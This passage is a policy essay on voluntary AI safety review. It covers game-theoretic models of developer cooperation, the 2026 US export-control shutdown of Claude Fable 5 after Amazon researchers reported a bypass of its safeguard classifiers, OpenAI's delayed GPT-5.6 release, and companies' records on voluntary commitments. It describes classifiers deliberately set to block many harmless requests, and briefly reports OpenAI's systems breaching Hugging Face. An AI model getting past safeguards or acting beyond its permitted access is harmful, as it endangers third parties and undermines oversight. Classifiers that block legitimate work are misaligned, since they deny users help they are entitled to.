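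| Developers that join | Chance of the law | Each member bears | Each outsider bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | – | 50 |
| 1 | 42% | 62 | 42 |
| 2 | 34% | 54 | 34 |
| 3 | 26% | 46 | 26 |
| 4 | 18% | 38 | 18 |
| 5 | 10% | 30 | – |

If all five developers join, each bears a cost of 30, compared with 50 if none join. A developer that leaves the full group saves 20 but raises the chance of the law from 10% to 18%, which costs it 8. It then bears 18, while the four that remain bear 38 each. Staying out while others join is called free-riding. However many others join, joining costs a developer 20 and brings it a benefit of 8, while the other four gain 32 in total. Each developer therefore prefers to stay out, so nobody joins and all five bear 50.

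The 0.08 is the most questionable number, because members of Congress drafted mandatory rules even though most of the leading American developers already had testing agreements in 2026. If joining hardly affects the chance of a law, then influencing legislation is an even weaker reason for a developer to join.

### When a coalition holds together

Economists borrowed their test for a lasting coalition from the study of cartels. *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) considers a group of firms that agrees on a high price while smaller competitors follow it. The outsiders do disproportionately well because they get the high price without limiting their own output. The cartel can still be stable if no member would gain by leaving (internal stability) and no outsider would gain by joining (external stability).

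In the example of the five developers, a coalition of k is internally stable only if each member bears no more than it would as an outsider to a coalition of k − 1. This requires 70 − 8k to be no greater than 58 − 8k, which is never true, so the only stable coalition is the empty one. By contrast, d’Aspremont and colleagues showed that some stable cartel always exists among a finite number of identical firms, though it may leave many firms outside.

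In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) applied the idea to treaties, which no outside authority can enforce, and found that they achieve little when many countries are involved. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, found that full cooperation can fail among three countries or hold among 200, depending on the problem. Having few frontier AI developers therefore does not guarantee that they will all cooperate. In the example, five members are too many because each keeps so little of the benefit it creates.

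The temptation to leave also depends on what the coalition requires of its members. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares agreements between two rival states by how much each would increase the first defector's chance of winning the race. By that measure, a 30-day review should be fairly easy to sustain, since a developer that skips it gains at most 30 days. The temptation to break a year-long pause would be far greater. But an agreement that greatly reduced the risk of catastrophe would give every party more to lose by abandoning it.

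### Benefits for members only

In the example, a developer is 12 worse off inside the scheme than outside it. A benefit worth more than 12 to each member, which outsiders cannot get, would therefore keep all five in, as would a penalty of more than 12 for staying out.

The political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash built a theory of voluntary programmes around such benefits. They treat a programme as a club whose members meet standards that benefit the public. In return, members get something the club can withhold from everyone else, mainly the good reputation that comes with membership. The standards have to be demanding enough for membership to improve a member's reputation. The club also has to check that members comply, because those that ignore the standards make membership less valuable to the others.

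The US Environmental Protection Agency has given members special treatment in some programmes but not in others. In one, it promised that joining would not affect how it enforced the law, according to Innes and Sam (2008). Its later Performance Track programme offered members less frequent reporting, more flexible air permits and quicker reviews of water permits.

Executive Order 14409 offers developers few club benefits, which only participants receive. Participants have a say in choosing trusted partners, but Anthropic was already choosing its own for Mythos before the order. Government business would be a better club benefit, because agencies can refuse to buy from non-participants. It would matter a great deal to a company with large federal contracts but very little to one that sells mainly to consumers.

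Insurance could also separate members from outsiders. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) identifies a free-rider problem among frontier developers and proposes that the law require them to carry insurance, preferably in a form that encourages them to pool their risks. This could in effect force them into a shared system of self-regulation. It might also raise their profits, since a serious accident at one company could destroy public trust in all of them. But developers could no longer choose to stay out, so this solution to free-riding would make the scheme much less voluntary.

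### All or nothing

A minimum-participation rule works without any private benefit. Suppose the government declares that the scheme lapses if any of the five developers leaves. Leaving would then restore the original chance of the law, so a developer inside the full group compares 30 with 50 and stays.

It is hard to believe that the government would carry out the rule. Once one developer had left, the other four would each bear 38 if the scheme continued and 50 if it lapsed, and the government would rather test four companies' models than none. Everyone would have a reason to ignore the rule, and a developer that foresaw this would leave. Even if everyone believes the rule will be carried out, the scheme may never start, because a developer that expects another to refuse gains nothing by signing up.

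Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, showed that an industry-wide threat can itself create a minimum level of participation. In their model, a regulator sets a pollution limit for an industry and threatens to tax every firm if the industry misses it. They begin with two identical firms. If both cut pollution, each earns 96. If neither does, both are taxed and each earns 64. If only one participates, it meets the industry's limit by making the whole cut itself and earns 84, while the other earns 100. The participant continues because stopping would trigger the tax and reduce its earnings to 64, and the free-rider stays out because joining would reduce its earnings to 96.

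With more firms, the only stable coalition that meets the target is the smallest one whose members do at least as well as they would under the tax. Every member knows that if it left, the others would no longer find it worthwhile to continue. For the five developers, this coalition has three members, who bear 46 each. With only two members, each would bear 54 and would rather risk legislation. A government that required at least three participants could therefore get three, with the other two developers bearing only 26 each.

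This is more reassuring for pollution than for AI. A factory can fully make up for its neighbour's emissions by cutting more of its own, but a developer can't make up for a rival's untested model by testing its own twice. Even for pollution, Dawson and Segerson found that the voluntary route costs society more than the tax, because a few firms make deep, expensive cuts while others make none.

Foresight might partly replace a formal rule. Kamijo and Nakanishi revisited the cartel problem with firms that look ahead and a cartel that can adjust its pricing, and found that relatively large cartels can last. The simpler calculation assumes that a developer leaving the group of five expects the other four to stay. If it expects them to leave too, it will compare its 30 inside with 50 outside, and stay. That expectation is plausible because the leading AI companies watch one another closely.

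### When an accident would hurt everyone

A disaster caused by one company's model could ruin the others too, so developers might hold back even without a threat from government. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examined that possibility in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* in September, after the heads of several American developers had endorsed slowing frontier AI development.

The model has two profit-maximising firms. Each chooses how fast to improve its technology, from zero (a pause) to one (a race). A safety threshold, representing the progress of safety research or society's preparedness, advances at a fixed speed g between zero and one. Once the more capable firm passes the threshold, a disaster becomes possible, and its probability stays the same or rises as the firm moves further past the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profits rise with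 its own capability at a rate α and fall with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

If both firms race, their profits grow at the rate α − β. If both keep level with the safety threshold, profits grow more slowly, at g(α − β), but there is no risk. Starting level at the threshold, the two firms do at least as well by pacing together as by racing together when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

where λ is the "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster that would make racing worth exactly what it is worth under the model's changing risk. If profits would grow by 20% a year in a race and safety advances at half the racing speed, λ has to be at least 10% a year.

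Each firm must also resist the temptation to race ahead alone. Fudenberg and Koh found that firms race when the hazard is low. When it is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. At intermediate levels, either can be an equilibrium, and the firms' expectations of each other matter a great deal. Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, but racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can race.

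The firms find pacing harder if they can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival responds. A government review of unreleased models could reduce this problem if competitors learned something from it, but they learn nothing from the NSA's review because it is secret.

The model's result depends heavily on the assumption that a disaster ends both firms' profits. In July, OpenAI's systems breached Hugging Face, which harmed that company but did not put OpenAI or its competitors out of business. A developer that expects accidents of that size has a weaker reason to hold back than one that expects a catastrophe. The model also has only two firms, and a third that cared less about the risk could spoil an arrangement that suited the other two.

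Even developers that want to cooperate must negotiate an agreement. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) models several laboratories that would all suffer the same loss if safety work failed, and still finds direct cooperation between them currently unprofitable. Having few laboratories makes it easier to find partners and notice violations, but they would still have to agree on how to share intellectual property, draft a contract without revealing secrets before signing it, and check each other's compliance. A trusted government tester could do some of this checking, which is an argument for a public scheme even when developers are willing to cooperate.

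### Commitments that punish only cheats

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) makes the most direct case for voluntary schemes. It models how strategies spread through a population of developers who tend to copy whoever has been successful, rather than calculate what rivals will do. Developers race in pairs for a large prize. A safe developer pays for precautions and moves at a speed of one, while an unsafe developer skips them and moves faster, at speed *s*, but risks a disaster that wipes out its winnings.

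The outcome depends on the probability of that disaster and on s, the speed of an unsafe developer relative to a safe one. If the probability is below 1 − 1/s, unsafe development spreads and is also best for the developers as a group. If it is above 1 − 1/(3s), safe development spreads and is best for the group. Between these values, the group would do better if everyone were safe, but unsafe development spreads. When an unsafe developer is one and a half times as fast as a safe one, this happens at disaster probabilities from about 33% to 78%.

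Punishing all unsafe developers can help in the dilemma range, but it also discourages risks that would benefit the group. Han and colleagues therefore let each pair of developers agree in advance to be safe, and punished only a developer that broke the agreement, by slowing it down. A developer that openly refused to agree faced no punishment. This produced more safety across the dilemma range than punishment alone, without suppressing the beneficial risks. It worked about as well when an outside institution punished violations. When punishment was inefficient, some developers made the agreement and then broke it.

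In much of the model's dilemma range, developers do not benefit from refusing to commit to safety. The most successful developers are safe only with a partner that also commits, and they race against any that refuses, so an outsider cannot take advantage of their restraint. CAISI's agreements with developers, as NIST describes them, do not make one developer's commitment conditional on another's. They are also not legally binding, whereas the model depends on effective punishment for developers that break their commitments.

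The model also counts only the developers' own gains and losses. A one-in-four chance of disaster can be acceptable under it because the only loss counted is the risk-taking developer's winnings. That may be reasonable for a product that fails in the market, but not for an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon, since most of the harm would fall on people who had no part in the race.

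### Large and small developers

Most of these models assume identical firms, but frontier developers differ greatly. The example changes if the largest of the five developers is much more important politically than the others. If it lowers the chance of the law by 0.24 when it joins, and each of the others lowers it by only 0.04, the largest gains 24 for a cost of 20. It therefore joins alone, and its expected cost falls from 50 to 46. The other four stay out, each with an expected cost of 26. The government would have to offer each of them a private benefit worth more than 16 to bring them in.

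A smaller company may not face the threat. For example, one that expected to stay below the thresholds in Anthropic's proposed law would have no reason to pay for a review to prevent that law. The developer with the leading model can lose 30 of its 49 days at the top to delay, while a developer in fourth place has no lead to lose and may use the time to catch up. The largest developer may therefore have both the strongest political reason to join and the strongest commercial reason to stay out.

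The five companies with CAISI agreements joined even though the simplest version of the example predicts that none would. They may value the early warning, or find the agreements a very small burden. They may also expect the government to make business harder for a company that refuses.

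## Government pressure behind a voluntary scheme

In June 2026 the Trump administration showed that it could disrupt a developer's business without any law on safety review. It used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models, and two weeks later it got OpenAI to hold back the general release of GPT-5.6. Both companies had testing agreements with CAISI. The new voluntary review had no rules yet, and officials had until August to write them.

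### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was released only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5's safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look dangerous. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got slightly past them would still be some way from anything harmful.

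By Friday 12 June, the government knew of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke by telephone with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and officials then contacted Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026).

The administration and Anthropic describe that day differently. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official says the administration spent hours trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic says the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Digital Today reports that the NSA reviewed Amazon's findings and that officials judged the evidence sufficient. About six senior officials, including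 Bessent, Lutnick and Cairncross, then argued with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, over three calls, but he wouldn't withdraw the models.

Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. The company now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, whether in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone that night.

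Officials gave more than one reason. David Sacks, the former AI czar, said the bypass allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). In the letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). The two concerns are compatible, since a foreign intelligence service could exploit a weak safeguard. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details.

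Anthropic responded the same evening with its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company called the bypass narrow and its results minor, and said that other public models could produce them. It said it knew of no "universal jailbreak", a single method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. It also doubted that any developer could rule out narrow bypasses, and argued that recalling models over them would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if every developer were held to that standard. Anthropic's later tests found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could match what Fable 5 had done in the Amazon report. If so, the shutdown did very little to limit what an attacker could do. However, these were the company's own tests, and the government has not published the evidence it acted on.

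Commerce lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June, it dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff, as Tech Policy Press reports. On 30 June it withdrew all the controls, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day.

Anthropic had to make concessions in return. It trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported bypass in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. It promised government testers expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff working alongside them. It also promised to notify officials quickly of serious bypasses, provide computing power for government research, and work towards a voluntary industry standard. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* quotes a letter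 in which Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks associated with the models".

### An order that needs no new law

The Commerce Department controls exports of "dual-use" goods and technology, those with both civilian and military uses, mainly under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the act through regulations that let it notify a single company, in a confidential "is informed" letter, that the company now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

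Congress has already given the bureau this power, so officials don't need a new statute. They don't have to publish a draft and invite comments, as they often would for a general rule. They also don't need to set a threshold for capability or computing power, because they name a company and product rather than a class of products. The licence requirement applies as soon as the letter arrives. Lutnick warned Anthropic of civil and criminal penalties if it failed to comply, according to News Times (2026). The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the Anthropic order had gone through no interagency review and that none was required, S&P Global (2026) reports.

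Executive Order 14409 leaves such powers intact, so a developer can receive a letter after either declining or completing the order's review.

In his letter, Lutnick cited two legal provisions, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines. One covers military-intelligence uses by users from specified countries, and the other allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Lutnick also relied on the concept of a "deemed export" to reach people inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil, the regulations treat the release as an export to that person's home country.

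### Whether using a model counts as an export

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Lawyers disagree about whether the order was lawful. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, finds the legal authority for it plausible, while the Harvard Law Review calls its legal basis "novel and uncertain".

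The main doubt is what counts as a "release". An Anthropic engineer who works directly with a model's weights probably receives the technology. A customer who types a question and gets an answer never sees the weights or the code. BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its regulations, and explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release of it.

Commerce could reply that access to a model can amount to having it. A competitor can copy some of a model's abilities by sending it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers, a process called distillation. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review finds the reply weak because of how the regulations treat ordinary software. Giving a foreigner in the United States "object code", the form of a program that a computer runs, is not a deemed export, even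 though a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code.

Rozenshtein considers another argument, that the model's answers are the exports. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, and an answer that helped somebody build a tool for cyberattacks might qualify. But Lutnick restricted the models themselves, for all purposes. To defend so broad a ban on this theory, Commerce would have to show that Fable 5's safeguards were too weak to stop the dangerous answers, which Anthropic disputes. Rozenshtein also points out that in January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. The House evidently thought existing law did not clearly cover them.

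The order was also much broader than the military-intelligence provision it partly relied on. That provision concerns users from countries such as Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order shut out customers in Britain and Japan.

The company Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which may leave the court with little to decide. The legal doubts offer developers limited reassurance, because ignoring a letter could mean criminal penalties and a lawsuit could easily take longer than the ban. Anthropic complied within hours while saying publicly that the order was wrong.

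The R Street Institute, a think tank that called the episode a fiasco, objects that export controls work only where officials can control a physical chokepoint. This is a good objection to controls on software that people can copy and pass on, but it is weaker for Fable 5, which customers could reach only through Anthropic and the cloud companies that offered it. Because Anthropic could switch the model off in an evening, the government only had to control Anthropic.

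### OpenAI accepts a request

OpenAI had been working with officials on the release of GPT-5.6 since before Fable 5 went offline. In late June, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked it to limit the first release to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Lutnick discussed the model with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 24 June. According to Axios, Lutnick wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved it. Techopedia describes the conversation as a reported warning not to release GPT-5.6 publicly without prior approval. A source told Axios that the government stepped in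 because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

OpenAI agreed. On 26 June it gave selected partners its flagship version, Sol, and two cheaper versions, Terra and Luna. It sent the government a list of proposed customers and got feedback, but its executives could not say how the White House was deciding, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI argued that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer networks. It went along with the process because it thought that was the best route to a wide release within weeks. OpenAI assessed Sol as below the "Critical" level of cyber risk in its safety framework.

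CAISI tested the model further while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light. OpenAI made the model generally available on 9 July, 13 days after the limited release.

A White House official rejected that description. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said in a statement reported by Axios' *Scoop* (2026), adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. This was formally true, because OpenAI had received a request, not an order. But when OpenAI accepted, Anthropic's models had been offline for two weeks because Anthropic had refused a request. And a week before the official's statement, Lutnick had written that the government worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

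The charge that the American scheme is voluntary in name only rests largely on these two cases. In June, officials delayed one release and reversed another, which shows that a developer with a sufficiently capable model could not count on releasing it when it wanted. The cases don't show that officials forced anyone into the review under Executive Order 14409, because that review had not yet started.

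### What cooperation buys

Anthropic says its teams worked with the US government, UK AISI and private testers in the weeks before launch to attack Fable 5's safeguards, for thousands of hours in total. A voluntary scheme would involve roughly this kind of cooperation, yet the government ordered the model off the market three days after launch. Officials could respond that testing before release can't rule out the later discovery of a flaw, and that they have to act on new evidence. Even so, a developer deciding whether to cooperate would want to know how much cooperation reduces the risk of such an order.

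Whether government pressure persuades a developer to accept voluntary testing depends on how much better officials treat companies that cooperate than companies that refuse. Suppose, for illustration, that a shutdown would cost a developer 100, and that a developer that refuses testing has a 20% chance of being shut down. If testing cuts that chance to 5%, it saves the developer 15 on average, so a review that costs 10 is worth accepting. If testing cuts the chance only to 18%, it saves 2 on average, and the developer should refuse the same review, even though the government's threat is just as severe.

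Testing may still have helped Anthropic after the order. CAISI's researchers examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong. A company without a working relationship with the testers might have waited longer than 18 days, so cooperation could shorten a shutdown even if it does little to prevent one.

Anthropic and OpenAI both worked with government testers before release. Anthropic refused when officials asked it to withdraw a model. OpenAI agreed to hold one back at their request. Its release was delayed by less than two weeks, during which selected customers could use the model, and the company avoided a sudden recall. A developer could conclude from these cases that agreeing to officials' requests matters more than submitting to their tests, though two cases are limited evidence, and the models and timing differed.

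A developer might also conclude that it should talk less about danger. Anthropic had argued that its first Mythos model was too dangerous to release broadly, and some observers, including the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, thought the company had invited the government's response. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Girnus as saying that Anthropic "wrote the legal predicate themselves and called it a brand". If frank warnings make a shutdown more likely, companies have a reason to publish fewer of them. Losing that information matters more in a voluntary scheme than in a compulsory one, because officials in a voluntary scheme can't demand it.

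### Whether pressure makes the scheme work

One argument for government pressure is that testers in a voluntary review can only ask a developer to fix a serious flaw, and the developer takes the request more seriously if officials can stop sales. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless sets out the argument for acting quickly. If officials believe that a bypass could give foreigners dangerous cyber capabilities, the cautious course is to suspend access first and settle the technical merits later. The company can recover from a few weeks without a product, but an attacker would keep whatever they had learned in the meantime.

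The pressure also led developers to cooperate more. Anthropic promised staff, computing power and expanded early access, which is more than the order calls for from any participant. OpenAI gave CAISI more time with GPT-5.6 before releasing it to the general public.

It is less clear how much this improved safety. If Anthropic's tests were right, the new classifier blocked something that users could already get from weaker models, and customers got more refusals as a result. The threat of a ban also has limits, because a ban hurts the government too, and a developer has less to fear from a ban it expects to be short. Rozenshtein notes that a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. Keven Knight, head of the security firm Talion, told ITPro that the United States could not have kept the ban in place much longer while China was launching rival systems.

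Critics object mainly to the lack of a standard. In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, spoke of the government's willingness to act "arbitrarily and abruptly". Just Security suggested that Commerce publish guidance on what the threat was, what a company must do to remove it, and whether other models might face the same treatment. Without such guidance, a developer can't tell in advance whether its safeguards are good enough. If Anthropic is right that every model's safeguards can be bypassed in narrow ways, officials could find grounds to act against any developer.

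Anthropic has begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a way to score the severity of a bypass. The score would depend on how much more the bypass lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Fable 5 bypass would score low on the first factor. A shared scale would give the two sides specific criteria to debate, but it would restrain the government only if officials adopted it. The companies would also be helping to write the test by which officials judged them.

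### Was Anthropic singled out?

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. It wanted to bar the military from using its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, while the Pentagon insisted on terms allowing "any lawful purpose". In February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon later declared the company a "supply chain risk", a designation Anthropic is challenging in court. After the June order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that every passing day proved the Pentagon right to have thrown the company out. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities.

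Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute, and senior officials called the controls a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate, according to Fortune (2026). The treatment of OpenAI gives their account some support, because within two weeks officials had also restricted that company, citing similar cyber capability, though they had no comparable dispute with it. But officials made a request of OpenAI and negotiated a delay, whereas they issued Anthropic an order backed by criminal penalties. Anthropic's refusal might explain the difference, and so might hostility towards the company. Ball, who knows the administration well, said at the time that he couldn't tell whether it was targeting Anthropic or being extremely hawkish about national security.

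Nobody outside the government can settle the question, because there is no published standard for comparing the two decisions. That is a problem even if officials acted in good faith. A developer that suspects favouritism will put its effort into staying on good terms with the administration, perhaps by avoiding public disagreements, which does nothing to make its models safer. The same suspicion can extend to customers, since officials were deciding which organisations could use GPT-5.6 Sol first without saying how.

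In an essay published days before the letter arrived, Amodei asked that any government power to block models come with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Several of the bills now before Congress would write a blocking power into law, but until one passes, Commerce can send another letter at its own discretion.

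## Whether companies keep voluntary safety promises

In July 2023 seven AI companies gave the Biden White House eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to red-team their models, share information about risks with governments and each other, and protect their model weights. The White House set up no system for checking whether the companies kept these promises, so the best evidence comes from outside researchers.

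### Scoring the 2023 commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on a passage of the original text. The promise to red-team, for example, became three questions: whether the company tests its models internally, whether it brings in outside testers, and whether the tests cover all the risks the commitment lists. A company got a point if it had published enough to show that it did what the passage described.

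Two of the authors separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on about 76% and settled the rest with their colleagues. They counted only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports.

The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. The later group had 15 months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signatories' business practices fitted the commitments better.

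The average of 53% is inflated by one commitment, which is to mark AI-generated audio and images so that people can recognise them. Companies did best on this commitment, averaging 92%, but half of the 16 make no models that produce audio or images and got most of these points because they had nothing to mark. Without the four questions on this commitment, the overall average falls to about 47%.

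The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 23% in another, because they count Palantir among the companies that scored zero in their text but give it full marks in their table. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies had published nothing that earned a point. The next lowest average, 34%, was for paying or otherwise encouraging outsiders to report flaws. Eight companies scored zero there, which is odd because a reward for finding flaws works only if people know about it.

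Companies averaged 35% on red-teaming, the promise closest to a safety review, and six scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show tests covering every risk on the list. They were also the only companies that scored for sharing non-public information with the government, which they did through testing agreements with CAISI that gave officials the access a review requires. All 16 companies scored for joining a forum where companies can share information, because they all belonged to a consortium that CAISI ran.

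### What silence means

A score of zero in this study can mean that a company broke its promise or that it kept the promise without saying so. Companies had not agreed to publish evidence for most of the commitments. They may also have good reasons not to disclose how they guard their model weights, since a detailed description would help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that each question on weight security was met by at least one company, so the others could probably disclose more without much danger.

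Public reporting is different because the companies promised to publish. Five companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) had reported safety evaluations well enough to earn the point. Microsoft, which was among the first to sign and had the fourth-highest score overall, did not earn it because the researchers found no public document that adequately reported the results of its safety evaluations.

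The commitments Microsoft signed in July 2023 covered only models more powerful than the industry's frontier at the time, which included GPT-4, so Microsoft could argue that its own models did not qualify. The September signatories accepted a version that covered any model more powerful than the company's own best one. Two companies that release similar models could therefore have different public reporting commitments.

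The companies' own accounts don't establish whether they kept their commitments. Meta claimed to have met the commitment on information sharing by publishing material about its models, but the researchers counted this as public reporting. Salesforce pointed to its programme that rewards people for finding security flaws, but didn't specify that it covered the company's AI systems. Writing for MIT Technology Review in 2024, the journalist Melissa Heikkilä had asked the first seven signatories about their progress, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less evidence of progress on information sharing and public reporting. The two inquiries largely agree, though they used different evidence.

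Neither study can show how much the commitments changed what companies did. All 16 companies described what their models could do, but they would have done that anyway to sell them. To measure that effect, researchers would need to know what each company would have done without the commitments, and the White House didn't ask companies to record what they had changed. Wang and colleagues suggest a report six months after signing that lists what the company did for each commitment.

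### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies signed a second set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories were more international than those of the White House commitments, and included Mistral, Samsung, Naver, G42 and the Chinese developer Zhipu as well as the main American laboratories. They promised better risk management, accountability for safe development, and enough transparency for outsiders to follow what they do. Nine of the 16 had also signed the White House commitments. Seven months after Seoul, those nine had published enough to earn an average score of about 64% on the White House commitments, compared with about 39% for the other White House signatories.

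The Seoul commitments centre on safety frameworks, documents in which developers explain which dangerous capabilities they will look for and what they will do if they find them. Each developer writes its own framework, sets the thresholds and usually judges for itself whether a model has crossed one, as OpenAI did when it placed GPT-5.6 Sol below its "Critical" level of cyber risk. A developer with lenient thresholds can publish its framework on time, follow it exactly and rank higher in a count of published frameworks, yet do less for safety than one that sets strict thresholds and occasionally falls short of them.

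*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, credits developers' safety frameworks with providing a foundation for frontier AI rules in California, New York and the European Union. But a developer can rewrite its framework unless a law fixes the contents.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, which set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Few voluntary promises in the industry were as specific about what the company would give up.

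Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Leads at the frontier usually last only weeks, so Anthropic may rarely be sure of one.

The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies more on disclosure. It provides for a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports, and sets rules for what the company publishes, what it may redact, and how it chooses outside reviewers and gives them access. It also includes recommendations for the whole industry and an appendix on commitments that relate to competitors.

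Anthropic's main reason for dropping its pause promise was competition. It argued that if one developer stopped to work on safety while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that with AI advancing so fast, he and his colleagues didn't feel that "it made sense for us to make unilateral commitments". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes both passages.

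Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and supported the change, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that the policy's text had warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. But he also conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was committing itself irrevocably.

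Some people got that impression from Anthropic's staff. On LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers, one critic commented on Karnofsky's post that in almost every conversation on the subject, Anthropic employees had described the policy as an explicit commitment and told the critic to hold the company to it. Another reader thought that Karnofsky's own statements had at least been consistent over the years. A third disagreed, because Karnofsky had earlier written a report called *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, and the pledge to pause if a model became dangerous enough was a commitment of that kind.

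In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz treated the issue as a matter of trust. He wrote that Anthropic had abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous, and had replaced specific commitments with aspirational goals.

Anthropic's argument about competition is serious. A pause by a single developer does little if its rivals are close behind and less careful, and it could do harm if the developer's safety research is better than theirs. But Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too. A pledge to pause restrains a company only when pausing would put it at a disadvantage, mainly because of competitors. A pledge that lapses under competition therefore does little in the cases that matter most. Withdrawing it may also affect those competitors. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms, expectations can determine whether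 the firms race or both hold back, and a firm that announces it won't stop gives the other less reason to stop.

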